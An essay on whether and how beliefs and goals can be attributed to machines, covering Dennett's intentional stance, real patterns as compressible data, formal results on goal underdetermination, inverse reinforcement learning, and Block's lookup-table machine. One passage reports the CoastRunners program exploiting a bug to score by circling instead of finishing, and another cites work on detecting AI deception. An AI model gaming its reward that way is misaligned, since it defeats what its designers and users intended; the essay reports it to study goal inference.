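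Dennett then improves the thermostat bit by bit. He gives it an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear to hear remarks about the cold, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably chilly. He lets it choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the device more complicated inside and harder to transfer to another job, until in practice only one interpretation of its states fits. Dennett sees no "magic moment" at which real representation begins, and he places household robots somewhere along this progression. On this view, a cleaner with a camera and a map has beliefs about the kitchen in a much richer sense than the three-state cleaner, which we could use as a barrier.

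### Patterns as short descriptions

*Real Patterns* makes the notion of a pattern exact. Dennett printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. The same program made every frame by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars. It then added random noise, between 1% and 50% depending on the frame. The bars are obvious with 1% noise and have vanished with 50%.

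Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the frame with 1% noise takes far fewer, because the sender can describe the bars and list the few exceptions. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of a random series as one that has no description shorter than the series. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

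We can apply this test to a robot's traces. Suppose the owner of machine A records sixteen evenings, writing four digits for each, with 0 for cleaning a room and 1 for docking. On fourteen evenings, the robot cleans three rooms and then docks, which gives 0001. On another evening the battery runs low after two rooms (0011), and on another it lasts through all four (0000). The record has 64 digits.

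Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, calculates the length of a description as *L*(*M*) + *L*(*D*|*M*), where *L*(*M*) is the number of bits in the model and *L*(*D*|*M*) is the number of extra bits needed to recover the data from it. For the owner's record, each exception adds 6 bits, because 6 bits can pick out one digit among 64. Like Gładziejewski, we can ignore the bits needed for instructions such as "repeat".

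| Description | Model | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record itself | 64 bits | 0 | 64 bits |
| "0001" every evening | 4 bits | 2 × 6 = 12 bits | 16 bits |
| "0" every time | 1 bit | 16 × 6 = 96 bits | 97 bits |

The evening routine is a real pattern because it cuts the length of the description from 64 to 16. Saying "it always cleans" and then listing the exceptions takes more than 64, so it is worse than copying out the record. Because the robot spends most of its time cleaning, a more efficient code for the exceptions would bring that total below 64, but nowhere near 16.

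Dennett stresses that two people can find different patterns in the same data and both be right. In his example, Jones bets on a simple pattern and accepts some losses as noise. Brown finds a further pattern in that noise and loses less often, but works harder for each bet, and both get rich. With machine A, Brown would read the battery gauge every evening and predict all sixteen correctly, while Jones would bet on "0001" and get two digits in 64 wrong.

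### When are beliefs shorter than the flowchart?

Dennett's most dramatic example of how the intentional stance saves calculation comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells devised by the mathematician John Conway. At each tick, a cell keeps its state if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if exactly three are, and is off otherwise. This rule is the grid's entire physics. In principle, a pattern of about 10¹³ cells could contain a general-purpose computer that plays chess. Somebody who recognised the chess player could predict the grid's future by working out White's best move, instead of using the physics to calculate trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

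The chess description lets an observer predict what the machine will do without knowing the position of every cell and with almost none of the calculation, though the prediction may be wrong. This advantage doesn't come from having a shorter rule, since Conway's rule takes only a sentence to state.

The intentional stance doesn't give us a similarly shorter description of the three-state cleaner, because its table has only three rows. To derive the same transitions from attitudes, we need a desire for clean floors, a desire to recharge that outweighs it when the charge is low, beliefs about the charge and the dock, and an assumption of rationality to connect them. This model is longer than the table. It also needs a longer list of exceptions, because a rational agent with these attitudes would go round the bin, so we would have to list every kind of obstacle that defeats this robot. For a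 simple thermostat, Dennett himself calls the intentional reading a "largely innocuous crutch" for people who don't understand the mechanism.

Suppose a robot cleaner has a map of ten rooms joined by twelve doors, each of which may be open or shut. The robot and the dock can each be in any room, so there are 10 × 10 × 2¹² = 409,600 possible situations. A flowchart with a separate branch for each would be enormous, but the description "it wants to reach the dock, and it knows where the dock is and which doors are open" covers all of them.

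But no programmer would draw that flowchart. A routine that searches for the shortest open route covers the same situations and fits on a page. The belief-desire description is not much shorter than this routine, but it saves us from working through the search by hand. It would also remain correct if the manufacturer replaced the routine with another that found equally good routes.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, discusses an animal that seeks food in many ways in response to various sensory inputs. He doubts that these behaviours have anything physiological in common that sets them apart from others. The description "It is looking for food" does unite them. The three-state cleaner seeks power in only one way and in response to one signal, so attributing a desire for power to it would not unite any behaviours that the table lists separately.

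### A tool for prediction or a fact about the robot?

Critics have found both instrumentalism and realism in Dennett's work. Instrumentalists hold that attributing attitudes is a tool for prediction and does not report inner facts, while realists hold that such attributions are true or false of something in the system. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an early critique later reprinted, quotes Dennett as calling beliefs and desires "idealized fictions". But Dennett's *True Believers* describes belief as perfectly objective, though visible only to someone who adopts the intentional strategy.

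Dennett liked to compare beliefs to centres of gravity. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in the middle, yet engineers rely on such points and get correct results. One critic objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and another that they are real. Dennett remarked that, on an optimistic view, the two objections cancelled out.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour comes from matching structures in the brain, written in a "language of thought". Dennett separated two claims that Fodor tied together. The first is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in what people do, which Dennett considered beyond serious doubt. The second is that something inside them with roughly the same structure produces the pattern. He thought some version of this would probably prove true but was far from obvious. Over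 its thirty recorded evenings, machine B behaved just as if it docked because its battery was low, though nothing in its controller responded to the battery.

Others have defended Dennett's position by comparing beliefs with the entities of physics. *The relevance of ontological commitments* (2014) reports the argument that we have as much reason to accept that beliefs exist as that electrons do, because predictive success is our only reason in both cases. *Everett and Structure* applies what it calls "Dennett's criterion" to tigers and to the quasi-particles of solid-state physics. By this criterion, a pattern is real if theories that include it explain well and predict reliably. Wants would pass this test more easily in a theory of the cleaner with the map than in one of the three-state cleaner, where they explain and predict nothing that the table doesn't.

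Dennett's realism is milder than a physicist's because it allows that there may be no further fact about which beliefs a person really has. He held that this might be so when two observers interpret the same person differently and predict her about equally well, even if they disagree about something as serious as whether she will take her own life. He thought this view was clearer than the labels "instrumentalism" and "realism", and left the choice between them to anyone who still found them helpful.

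### Agents that are not rational

Stich argues that Dennett's definition leaves no room for people's mistakes. An ideally rational system never contradicts itself and believes everything that follows from its beliefs. But we easily understand that an astronaut sent his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window.

Dennett wrote that when we predict an agent's behaviour by assuming it is rational, and the prediction fails, we first suspect that the agent lacked some information or had other goals. Stich replies with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him the wrong change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to steal two cents.

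Dennett answers in *True Believers* that we start by assuming perfect rationality and revise that assumption downward as circumstances require. In a passage Stich quotes, he also grants that people draw on experience of how others think, but insists that they add it to a rational framework. If somebody is too confused for any interpretation to work well, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

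Stich thinks this is an improvement but doubts that anyone knows what a system "ought" to believe, such as whether a frog should believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food. He would rather compare others with ourselves than with an ideal.

The reply works better for the boy than for a cleaner that drives into the same bin forty times. We can attribute less and less rationality to the cleaner, until we no longer assume it can learn, plan or notice obstacles, but by then our description only restates its state table. The boy is poor at arithmetic, but he still has thousands of beliefs that help us predict what he will do next.

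Stich also argues that prediction can't be all that matters. Dennett had conceded that our view of some "people" would change if we discovered that Martians were operating them as puppets by remote control. Yet the puppets would be as predictable as before. Suppose a neighbour secretly steers the cleaner over the internet. It goes round bins and finds the dock wherever the owner puts it, and the intentional stance predicts it very well, but the beliefs about the kitchen are the neighbour's. The *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) nevertheless defines an intentional system as any system that the strategy predicts and explains, "whatever its innards". That would include Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a stored list.

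### Success as evidence

List keeps Dennett's test but changes what it shows. In at least some of Dennett's writings, to be an agent is just to be a system that the stance explains well. List worries that this makes agency depend on the observer. He treats the stance's success as an *indicator* of agency, in the way that a driving licence indicates that its holder can drive but isn't itself the ability to drive. Likewise, physicists explain a great deal by assuming that there is gravity, which is evidence that gravity exists. List thinks the evidence for agency is especially strong when we can't explain a system properly without the stance.

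This better explains the steered cleaner. Its clever detours were evidence that it was an agent, but they no longer support that conclusion once we learn that a neighbour was steering it. If predictability were the definition of agency, learning about the neighbour would not count against the cleaner being an agent.

List also denies that a complete low-level description shows that a system has no goals. A neuroscientist can describe a voter's brain without showing that the voter has no political preferences. Likewise, an engineer can't refute "it wants to recharge" merely by producing a flowchart. But the flowchart may remove the grounds for saying it, if it explains everything that the want would have explained, as it does for the three-state cleaner. On Dennett's definition, that robot is at best a believer of the thermostat's kind, and on List's reading there is hardly any evidence that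 it is an agent.

The two views differ more over the cleaner with the map. On Dennett's definition, a diagram matters only for the behaviour we can derive from it. If we have the whole policy and can use the stance to predict it usefully and voluminously, the robot is an intentional system, whatever a diagram of its running program shows. On List's reading, successful predictions are good evidence of agency, but examining the program could still strengthen or weaken the case. An engineer could look for states that represent the dock and the goal of reaching it, and check whether the robot's movements depend on them. List requires this dependence for control over one's actions.

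## Can complete knowledge of behaviour single out one set of beliefs and goals?

Dennett's definition of an intentional system allows more than one set of beliefs and desires to predict what the system does. To find out how many would, we can suppose that we know a robot's whole policy. Moore's theorem means that we could never learn the whole policy from recorded runs, but supposing we know it removes all doubt about what the robot would do, so we only have to ask why it would do it.

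### Trading a belief for a desire

The cleaner is in the hall when its battery light comes on, and it heads for the kitchen. It may want power and believe the dock is in the kitchen, or it may want to leave the hall and believe the kitchen door is the only exit.

The policy also specifies what the cleaner would do if the dock were in the bedroom. Suppose the cleaner would go there. A desire for power seems to explain this better, but a desire to leave the hall can also explain it if we change the belief as well. Perhaps the cleaner thinks that the only unlocked door is the one the dock's signal comes through. This would be an odd belief, but the policy can't rule it out, because a policy contains only inputs and outputs.

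If we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. *General agents contain world models* (2025) lists the three cases. Planning works out a policy from beliefs and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning works out a goal from a policy and a model of the world, and the paper's own method works out the agent's model of the world from a policy and a goal. Somebody who knows only the policy has just one of the three, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes attribution in that position as "very underdetermined".

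Some of this uncertainty is harmless. The same paper gives the example of someone who gets to the office and realises that their keycard is at home. There may be no answer to whether this person believes it is in the bedroom or on a flat surface, and most predictions don't require one. The uncertainty matters much more if the candidate sets of beliefs and goals differ on what the robot is trying to do.

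### A goal for every policy

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes the problem mathematically. It starts with the *transducer*, which produces an output, possibly at random, then takes an input and turns into another transducer. A transducer represents everything a system would do, but not how the system works inside. Machine A from the earlier example, which docks when its battery runs low, is a transducer whose first output is "clean". If the input is "fine", it stays the same. If the input is "low", it becomes a transducer that outputs "dock" for ever.

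The second concept is a *teleo-environment*, another transducer, which takes the robot's actions as inputs and produces its sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal, either "success" or "nothing", that the robot doesn't receive. The robot's supposed goal is for success to occur at least once. A teleo-environment represents the house the observer thinks the robot believes in and what the observer thinks it wants there, so it need not resemble the actual house. On one reading of the cleaner, the house has a dock in the kitchen, and success occurs when the charging contacts touch. On the other, the house has a hall with one exit, and success occurs when the robot gets out.

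A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of success in it. If a robot's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, McGregor and colleagues call the attribution of the corresponding beliefs and goal *permissible*, because we can consistently treat the robot as a perfectly rational agent that has them.

The first result is that every system has at least one permissible attribution. The proof needs only an environment in which every policy has zero probability of success. All policies are then equally good, so all are optimal. We could therefore attribute the same unachievable goal to a vacuum cleaner or a doorstop.

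We might try to exclude such cases by requiring the environment to have only one optimal policy. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the same authors prove that this excludes only policies that involve chance. Every deterministic policy, meaning one that always gives the same action after the same history, is the unique optimum for some teleo-environment. For machine A, the environment in their proof works like this:

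1. At each step, it reports "fine" or "low" at random, with equal probability.
2. At each step, success occurs with probability 3/4.
3. This continues for as long as the robot does what A would do. After the first action that A would not have taken, success never occurs again.

Machine A never deviates, so the probability that it has had no success after *n* steps is (1/4)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero. It therefore succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy has some chance of deviating before its first success, so its probability of success is lower.

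For example, machine B, which docks after three rooms, would succeed about 96.4% of the time in A's environment. It deviates from A at the second action if the first report is "low", which has a probability of 1/2, and the chance of no success by then is 1/16. It deviates at the third action if the reports are "fine, low" (probability 1/4, with a 1/64 chance of no success by then), and at the fourth if all three are "fine" (probability 1/8, with a 1/256 chance). After "fine, fine, low", it behaves like A for ever. Its total chance of failure is therefore 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/2048, or about 3.6%.

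Under this interpretation, A believes that it will lose any chance of reaching its goal unless it does exactly what it does. B's behaviour is likewise the only best policy in some environment, and so is that of a robot that drives into the same bin forty times. This isn't true of a robot that tosses a coin to choose between left and right, because its policy is a mixture of two others, and at least one of those must do as well as the mixture.

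Requiring the robot's beliefs to change sensibly as it learns does not help either. McGregor and colleagues prove that if an attribution is permissible now, an updated version will be permissible after the next step. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, but also assumes that the robot has not yet succeeded. This is reasonable because nothing the robot does after succeeding matters to its goal.

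McGregor and colleagues say that their framework can't rank permissible attributions as better or more natural, and that it doesn't capture Dennett's view that the intentional stance is far more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect it will rarely, if ever, be fruitful to say that an agent believes it must act exactly as it does. This attribution resembles Dennett's lectern example, because we must know the behaviour before we can choose a belief to fit it.

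The framework also doesn't describe how an agent reasons. Someone can believe that there are seven biscuits in a jar without believing that the square of their number is 49, but the framework can't separate the two beliefs, because both describe the same state of the jar. We therefore can't identify a robot's operative reason from a permissible attribution.

### Three robots that dock alike

McGregor and colleagues assume that the agent is perfectly rational and allow it to believe anything. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats the environment as known but allows any degree of irrationality. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring from an agent's behaviour what rewards it is pursuing. A *reward function* gives a score to each action in each situation. A *planner* turns a reward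 function into a policy, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function compatible with a policy if the planner produces that policy from that reward function. They prove that any reward function can be part of a compatible pair, because there is a planner that produces the policy whatever the rewards are.

They also describe three simple pairs that are compatible with any policy. For machine A after a "low" report, they are:

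| Pair | Score for docking | Score for cleaning | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maximiser that values docking | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest score |
| A minimiser that disvalues docking | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| A fixed rule with no values | 0 | 0 | Follows A's table and ignores the scores |

Before any "low" report, the scores for docking and cleaning change places. All three pairs produce machine A's policy in every situation.

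The difference would matter to an owner who wanted to help the robot by moving a bin away from the dock. Moving the bin would give the maximiser what it values and the minimiser what it disvalues, and would make no difference to the fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result about how badly such a helper might do. If any reward function could be the true one, then for every plan the helper might adopt, some reward function makes the plan fall short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

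### Why the simplest pair doesn't win

The minimiser seems a needlessly complicated explanation, so we might prefer the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description.

Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair gives us the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three pairs in the table consists of the policy and a few extra instructions, such as "ignore the scores" or "score 1 for whatever the policy does, then take the highest". All three are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be. More exactly, if a programming language needs at most *c* extra bits to convert a compatible pair into the policy and the policy into any of these three pairs, each of the three is within *c* bits of the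 simplest compatible pair.

We can also reverse any pair by putting a minus sign in front of both the rewards and the planner. This adds almost nothing to the pair's length, so even if a sensible pair were the simplest, its opposite would be nearly as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a human is more complex than these three. It would have to describe every bias precisely, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

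This argument is weaker for robots. The shortest description of the cleaner with the map may well combine a search for the shortest open route with the goal of reaching the dock, which would make this sensible pair close to the simplest. But a fixed rule can contain the same search without giving the robot any values, so preferring simplicity still doesn't single out one set of beliefs and goals.

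Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the fixed rule runs as fast as the policy does. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that someone could divide the possible situations into two groups and use a different one of the three pairs in each. They admit that complexity depends on the programming language, and that some language would describe the sensible pair with a single "0". But we would already need to know which pair was sensible to choose that language for this reason.

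### Assuming that the robot is rational

Most work on inverse reinforcement learning excludes the minimiser by assuming that agents choose well, or at least choose better actions more often than worse ones. This assumption can be very useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model that learned travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

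The assumption still leaves more than one possible reward function. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines the set of rewards that fit a policy under three different models of how agents choose. If the agent always takes a best action, the set includes the hopeless goal described earlier, a reward of zero for everything, because all actions are then equally good.

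If the agent instead chooses with some randomness, favouring better actions, then a reward of zero fits only an agent that chooses entirely at random. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states how much we can learn in that case. Suppose we know how the environment responds to actions and how much the agent discounts the future. Its behaviour then fixes the reward function *r* except for changes of this form:

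*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* E[Φ(*s*′)] − Φ(*s*)

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* the action, *s*′ the next situation, *β* the discount factor and E an average over what might happen next. Φ can be any function that assigns each situation a number. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous situations and actions, and allows for changes to rewards in cases that never come up.

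Suppose the bedroom opens onto the hall and the hall onto the kitchen. One cleaner gets 10 points for docking in the kitchen and loses a point for every minute it takes. A second cleaner gets the same rewards, but also gains a point whenever it moves a room closer to the dock and loses one whenever it moves a room further away. If we ignore discounting, every route from the bedroom to the dock earns the second cleaner exactly two extra points, however often it turns back, so both robots should make the same choices. We can't tell from those choices whether a cleaner values being in the hall for its own sake, but both reward functions give it a reason to dock. This uncertainty is much less serious than being unable to tell a maximiser from a minimiser.

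Observing the agent in more environments can narrow down the possible rewards further. Armstrong and Mindermann note that if the agent is optimal, seeing it act under every possible set of dynamics leaves only harmless differences between the remaining candidates, such as doubling all the rewards. But machine A always takes the same action after the same history, so the model of random choice doesn't fit it exactly. For A, we have to assume perfect choice again, which leaves the larger set of possible rewards.

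A similar limit applies to games with several players. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that one fixed pair of policies may not reveal the exact reward, and aims instead for a reward that leads to roughly the same best responses.

Observers can also be wrong about what the agent can do. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. A robot cleaner that never enters the bedroom might seem to dislike it, when its wheels can't get over the threshold.

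The assumption of rationality avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but only because it adds something that the policy doesn't contain. They call this a *normative assumption*, and think people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Assuming rationality could mislead us about the robot cleaner that drives into a bin forty times, because it would imply that the robot values hitting the bin.

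One remedy is to study how an agent plans when we already know its goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) mentions research that estimated people's driving skill, given that they didn't want to hit obstacles. We could test the cleaner the same way, but we would then have to assume that it plans equally well or badly in the rest of the house.

### Limits on memory

McGregor and colleagues suspect that the limits on an agent's memory and computing power might provide a way to rank attributions. In their framework, they represent a limit by comparing a policy only with others that stay within that limit.

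Their example is a driver who must take the second exit from a motorway but can't remember having passed any exits. If the driver continues at each exit with probability *p* and leaves with probability 1 − *p*, the chance of leaving at the second is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest, at 1/4, when *p* is 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the unique best policy for a driver with no memory, although a driver with a memory could succeed every time.

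The limit also affects which beliefs we can attribute over time. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the best policy is to leave at the next one, but the driver still tosses a coin. This behaviour no longer fits an updated version of the original beliefs. For agents with limited memory, requiring beliefs to update sensibly can therefore exclude attributions that would otherwise be permissible.

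But it doesn't exclude the trivial one for machine A. In the environment built around its own behaviour, A does better than every other policy, including those with the same limits. Limiting the robot's memory doesn't stop us from attributing strange beliefs to it. We would have to limit the beliefs themselves, and preferring simple ones raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

### Agent or device?

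Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, don't try to find the one correct goal. They ask how probable it is that a system is an agent, which they describe by what it is trying to achieve, and not a device, which they describe by how it reacts to inputs. They start with equal probabilities for the two and use Bayes' rule to update them:

P(agent | path) = *M*g / (*M*g + *M*d)

*M*g is the average probability that the agent models give to the observed path, and *M*d is the corresponding average for the device models.

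Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chose each move based on its last move and what was in front of it. This allows 4²⁴ rules, or more than 100 trillion, even without random errors. An agent wanted to reach one of the balloons, knew the map and usually took a shortest route. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

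| Path | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | Device | More than 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The third result is impressive because the method detected a goal even though the triangle took nearly twice as long as necessary. Another triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The method classed it as a device, although Orseau and colleagues admit that an observer might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls.

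But their list of goals didn't include avoiding walls or moving in circles. If it had, those paths could have looked much more like the work of an agent. Another path led towards one balloon and then changed course for another. The agent description of this path was far better when the agent models allowed changes of goal, but when they didn't, the device description of the same path was favoured by about a trillion to one.

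The method avoids the theorems by leaving out most of the explanations they rely on. Its agents know the map, so they can't believe that one wrong move will ruin everything, and they want only balloons. Orseau and colleagues also consider much wider sets of models, weighted by program length, but these make it harder to tell agents from devices. A device's program can contain a planner and a goal, so redescribing any agent as a device adds at most a fixed amount to the program's length. If the weights also penalise long running times, everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time agent models spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting for this with a heavier penalty on agents.

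They accept that the resulting probability depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. McGregor and colleagues go further and question whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. Still, if we have good grounds for thinking that a robot either follows a simple reactive rule or seeks one of a few particular goals, the method can use its behaviour to show which is more likely.

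### Evidence from outside the policy

If we know the robot's goal, we can learn a great deal about its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. An observer gradually changes the conditions until the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent must expect both to be equally good, which gives an equation for its estimates of their effects. The paper also reports a theorem about agents that respond almost optimally to a wide range of changes, including changes that hide information from them. In almost all cases, their policies reveal an approximate causal model of the parts of the world that matter to the goal, and the error disappears as their choices become optimal.

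We could use the same method on the cleaner with the map. If we know that it wants to reach the dock as quickly as possible, we can find out how long it thinks each route will take by lengthening one until it switches to another.

Knowing an agent's goal is not enough to identify its beliefs if we see it in only one environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work for its current patients. They ask which it would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug has altered, and construct two sets of beliefs that both fit everything observed so far. In one, the first treatment would succeed for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. The AI's choice would depend on which set it held, and we can't tell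 that from its record. If we had its whole policy, we could look up what it would do for these patients and reject one of the sets.

A machine's design history can be evidence of its goals. The cleaner's manufacturer can tell us that the docking routine is there to recharge the battery, which is a good reason to think the cleaner wants power rather than to leave the hall. But a system that learns may end up pursuing something its designers didn't want. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. It found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course, so it would have been wrong to infer its goal from the purpose of the race.

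The program that produces the behaviour is another source of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want to win his money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

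If Alice were following a program, we could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when her chances were good or when they were poor. Armstrong and Mindermann think inspecting the program could reveal what she wants even when her policy does not. They add that the labels in the program would have to mean what they appear to mean. McDermott raised the same problem about calling a loop "UNDERSTAND".

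## Does it matter what mechanism produces the behaviour?

Inspecting Alice's program could show whether she wanted to win or lose at poker, because two programs can make the same call while pursuing opposite goals. In this case, the mechanism is evidence about an attitude. Some philosophers go further and hold that the mechanism partly decides whether there is an attitude at all. On their view, one machine could think and another not, even if they behaved identically in every situation.

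### Two wires and a lamp

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles* (1984) describes a series of imaginary vehicles. One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each wheel with its own motor. Each sensor is wired to one of the motors, and the more light the sensor receives, the faster that motor turns.

Suppose a lamp stands ahead and to the right, so that the right sensor reads 8 and the left reads 5. If each wire runs to the motor on its own side, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, away from the lamp, slowing down as less light reaches its sensors. If the wires cross, the left wheel turns faster, and the vehicle swings towards the lamp, speeds up and hits it. Braitenberg called the first behaviour fear and the second aggression.

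"Fear" is a poor guide to what the uncrossed vehicle will do next, and the wiring diagram predicts two behaviours that "fear" does not. If the lamp is straight ahead, both sensors give the same reading, so both wheels turn at the same speed and the vehicle drives into the lamp. The vehicle also keeps no record of the lamp, so if the lamp is the only light in the room and somebody switches it off, the vehicle stops, even if it is still close to the lamp.

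*Braitenberg Vehicles*, a web page about a simulator of these machines, explains Braitenberg's "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention", according to which guessing a structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that behaves that way. Moore's theorem gives one reason for this, since an observer has to choose among all the machines that fit the behaviour, while a builder needs only one that works.

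### A robot that shoots at blue things

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. Its entire program is a loop:

1. Move forward a set distance.
2. Sweep the camera round, measuring the average red, green and blue values of the image.
3. If the blue value passes a threshold, stop and fire the laser at the part of the scene that corresponds to the blue area.
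4. Return to step 1.

Anyone watching would say that the robot wants to rid the world of blue objects. Alexander then imagines it in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object. Every time the robot enters, it shoots at the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector. Alexander also imagines giving the robot a side module with human-level intelligence and teaching it how projectors work. The loop still controls the laser, so the robot does the same thing.

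Next, Alexander puts a colour-inverting lens over the camera. Suppose each colour value runs from 0 to 255 and the threshold for blue is 200.

| Object | Red, green, blue without the lens | Fires? | Red, green, blue with the lens | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue uniform | 0, 0, 255 | Yes | 255, 255, 0 | No |
| Yellow coat | 255, 255, 0 | No | 0, 0, 255 | Yes |
| Grey projector | 128, 128, 128 | No | 127, 127, 127 | No |
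| White wall | 255, 255, 255 | Yes | 0, 0, 0 | No |

With the lens on, the robot shoots at yellow coats and doesn't shoot at blue uniforms. It doesn't resist the person who fits the lens or correct for the change, because its loop contains no step for either. So it is wrong to say that the robot wants to destroy blue objects. "It wants to see less blue" better fits what the robot does with the hologram and the lens, but a commenter on the essay points out that a robot with that aim could find a mirror and burn out its own camera, which this robot would never do.

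The program as Alexander describes it would also fire at white walls, because white is a mixture of full red, green and blue. So even "it shoots at whatever looks blue" isn't quite right. Alexander presumably had a better test for blue in mind, but someone who had seen the robot only in rooms without white walls would not know which test it used.

Alexander argues that patching the goal until it fits, for example to "minimise whatever your current visual system represents as blue, except holograms", is overfitting, meaning that the patched goal fits the known cases too closely to explain anything. He concludes that the robot executes behaviour and doesn't maximise or minimise anything. The goal of destroying blue things belonged to the Department of Homeland Security.

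McGregor and colleagues proved that every deterministic policy has a goal that fits it, so Alexander's conclusion has to be about the mechanism, not about whether a goal fits this policy. The loop doesn't represent the results of shooting or compare them with the results of doing something else.

Wei Dai, another commenter, proposed a second robot that models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers there to be fewer blue cells. Dai stipulated that it behaves just as the first robot does. By Alexander's standard, only the second robot has a goal. In the hologram and lens cases, new behaviour counted against the obvious goal, but no behaviour could distinguish these two robots.

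### A conversation written in advance

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, even if only one of them is intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, not being clever. He rejects the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. This view grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

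Block describes a machine that would pass an hour-long Turing test. Its programmers build a tree of possible conversations. They list every remark the judge might open with and write one sensible reply to each. Under each reply they list everything the judge might type next, and so on until the hour is up. During the test, the machine finds the judge's remark on its current branch, prints the reply stored there and moves down the tree.

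The tree is a scenario diagram that contains every run, and the machine works by following it. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

The tree grows very quickly with the number of turns. If the judge chooses from only 1,000 possible remarks at each of ten turns, the tree has 1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ branches. Eight billion people writing one reply a second would need about four trillion years to fill them in, nearly 300 times the age of the universe. If each reply could be stored in a single carbon atom, the ten-turn tree would weigh about twenty tonnes. A seventeen-turn tree would need more atoms than the Earth contains.

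Block's own figure is far larger. He supposes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation uses a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. The tree needs to branch only for what the judge might say, so if the judge types half the sentences, it has 10⁷⁵⁰ paths.

### Too big to build

Block argues that his example counts against his opponents even if, as some object, a machine this large could not exist. They claim that intelligence is the same thing as responding sensibly. If that were true, it would be logically impossible to have one without the other, so a single coherent example of sensible responses without intelligence refutes the claim.

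We have some reason to trust our judgement about this example, even though it is so far from anything we have met. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson point out in their textbook chapter *Four Challenges to Functionalism* that we already make the same judgement in familiar cases. For instance, someone who can find square roots only by looking them up in a printed table doesn't fully understand what a square root is.

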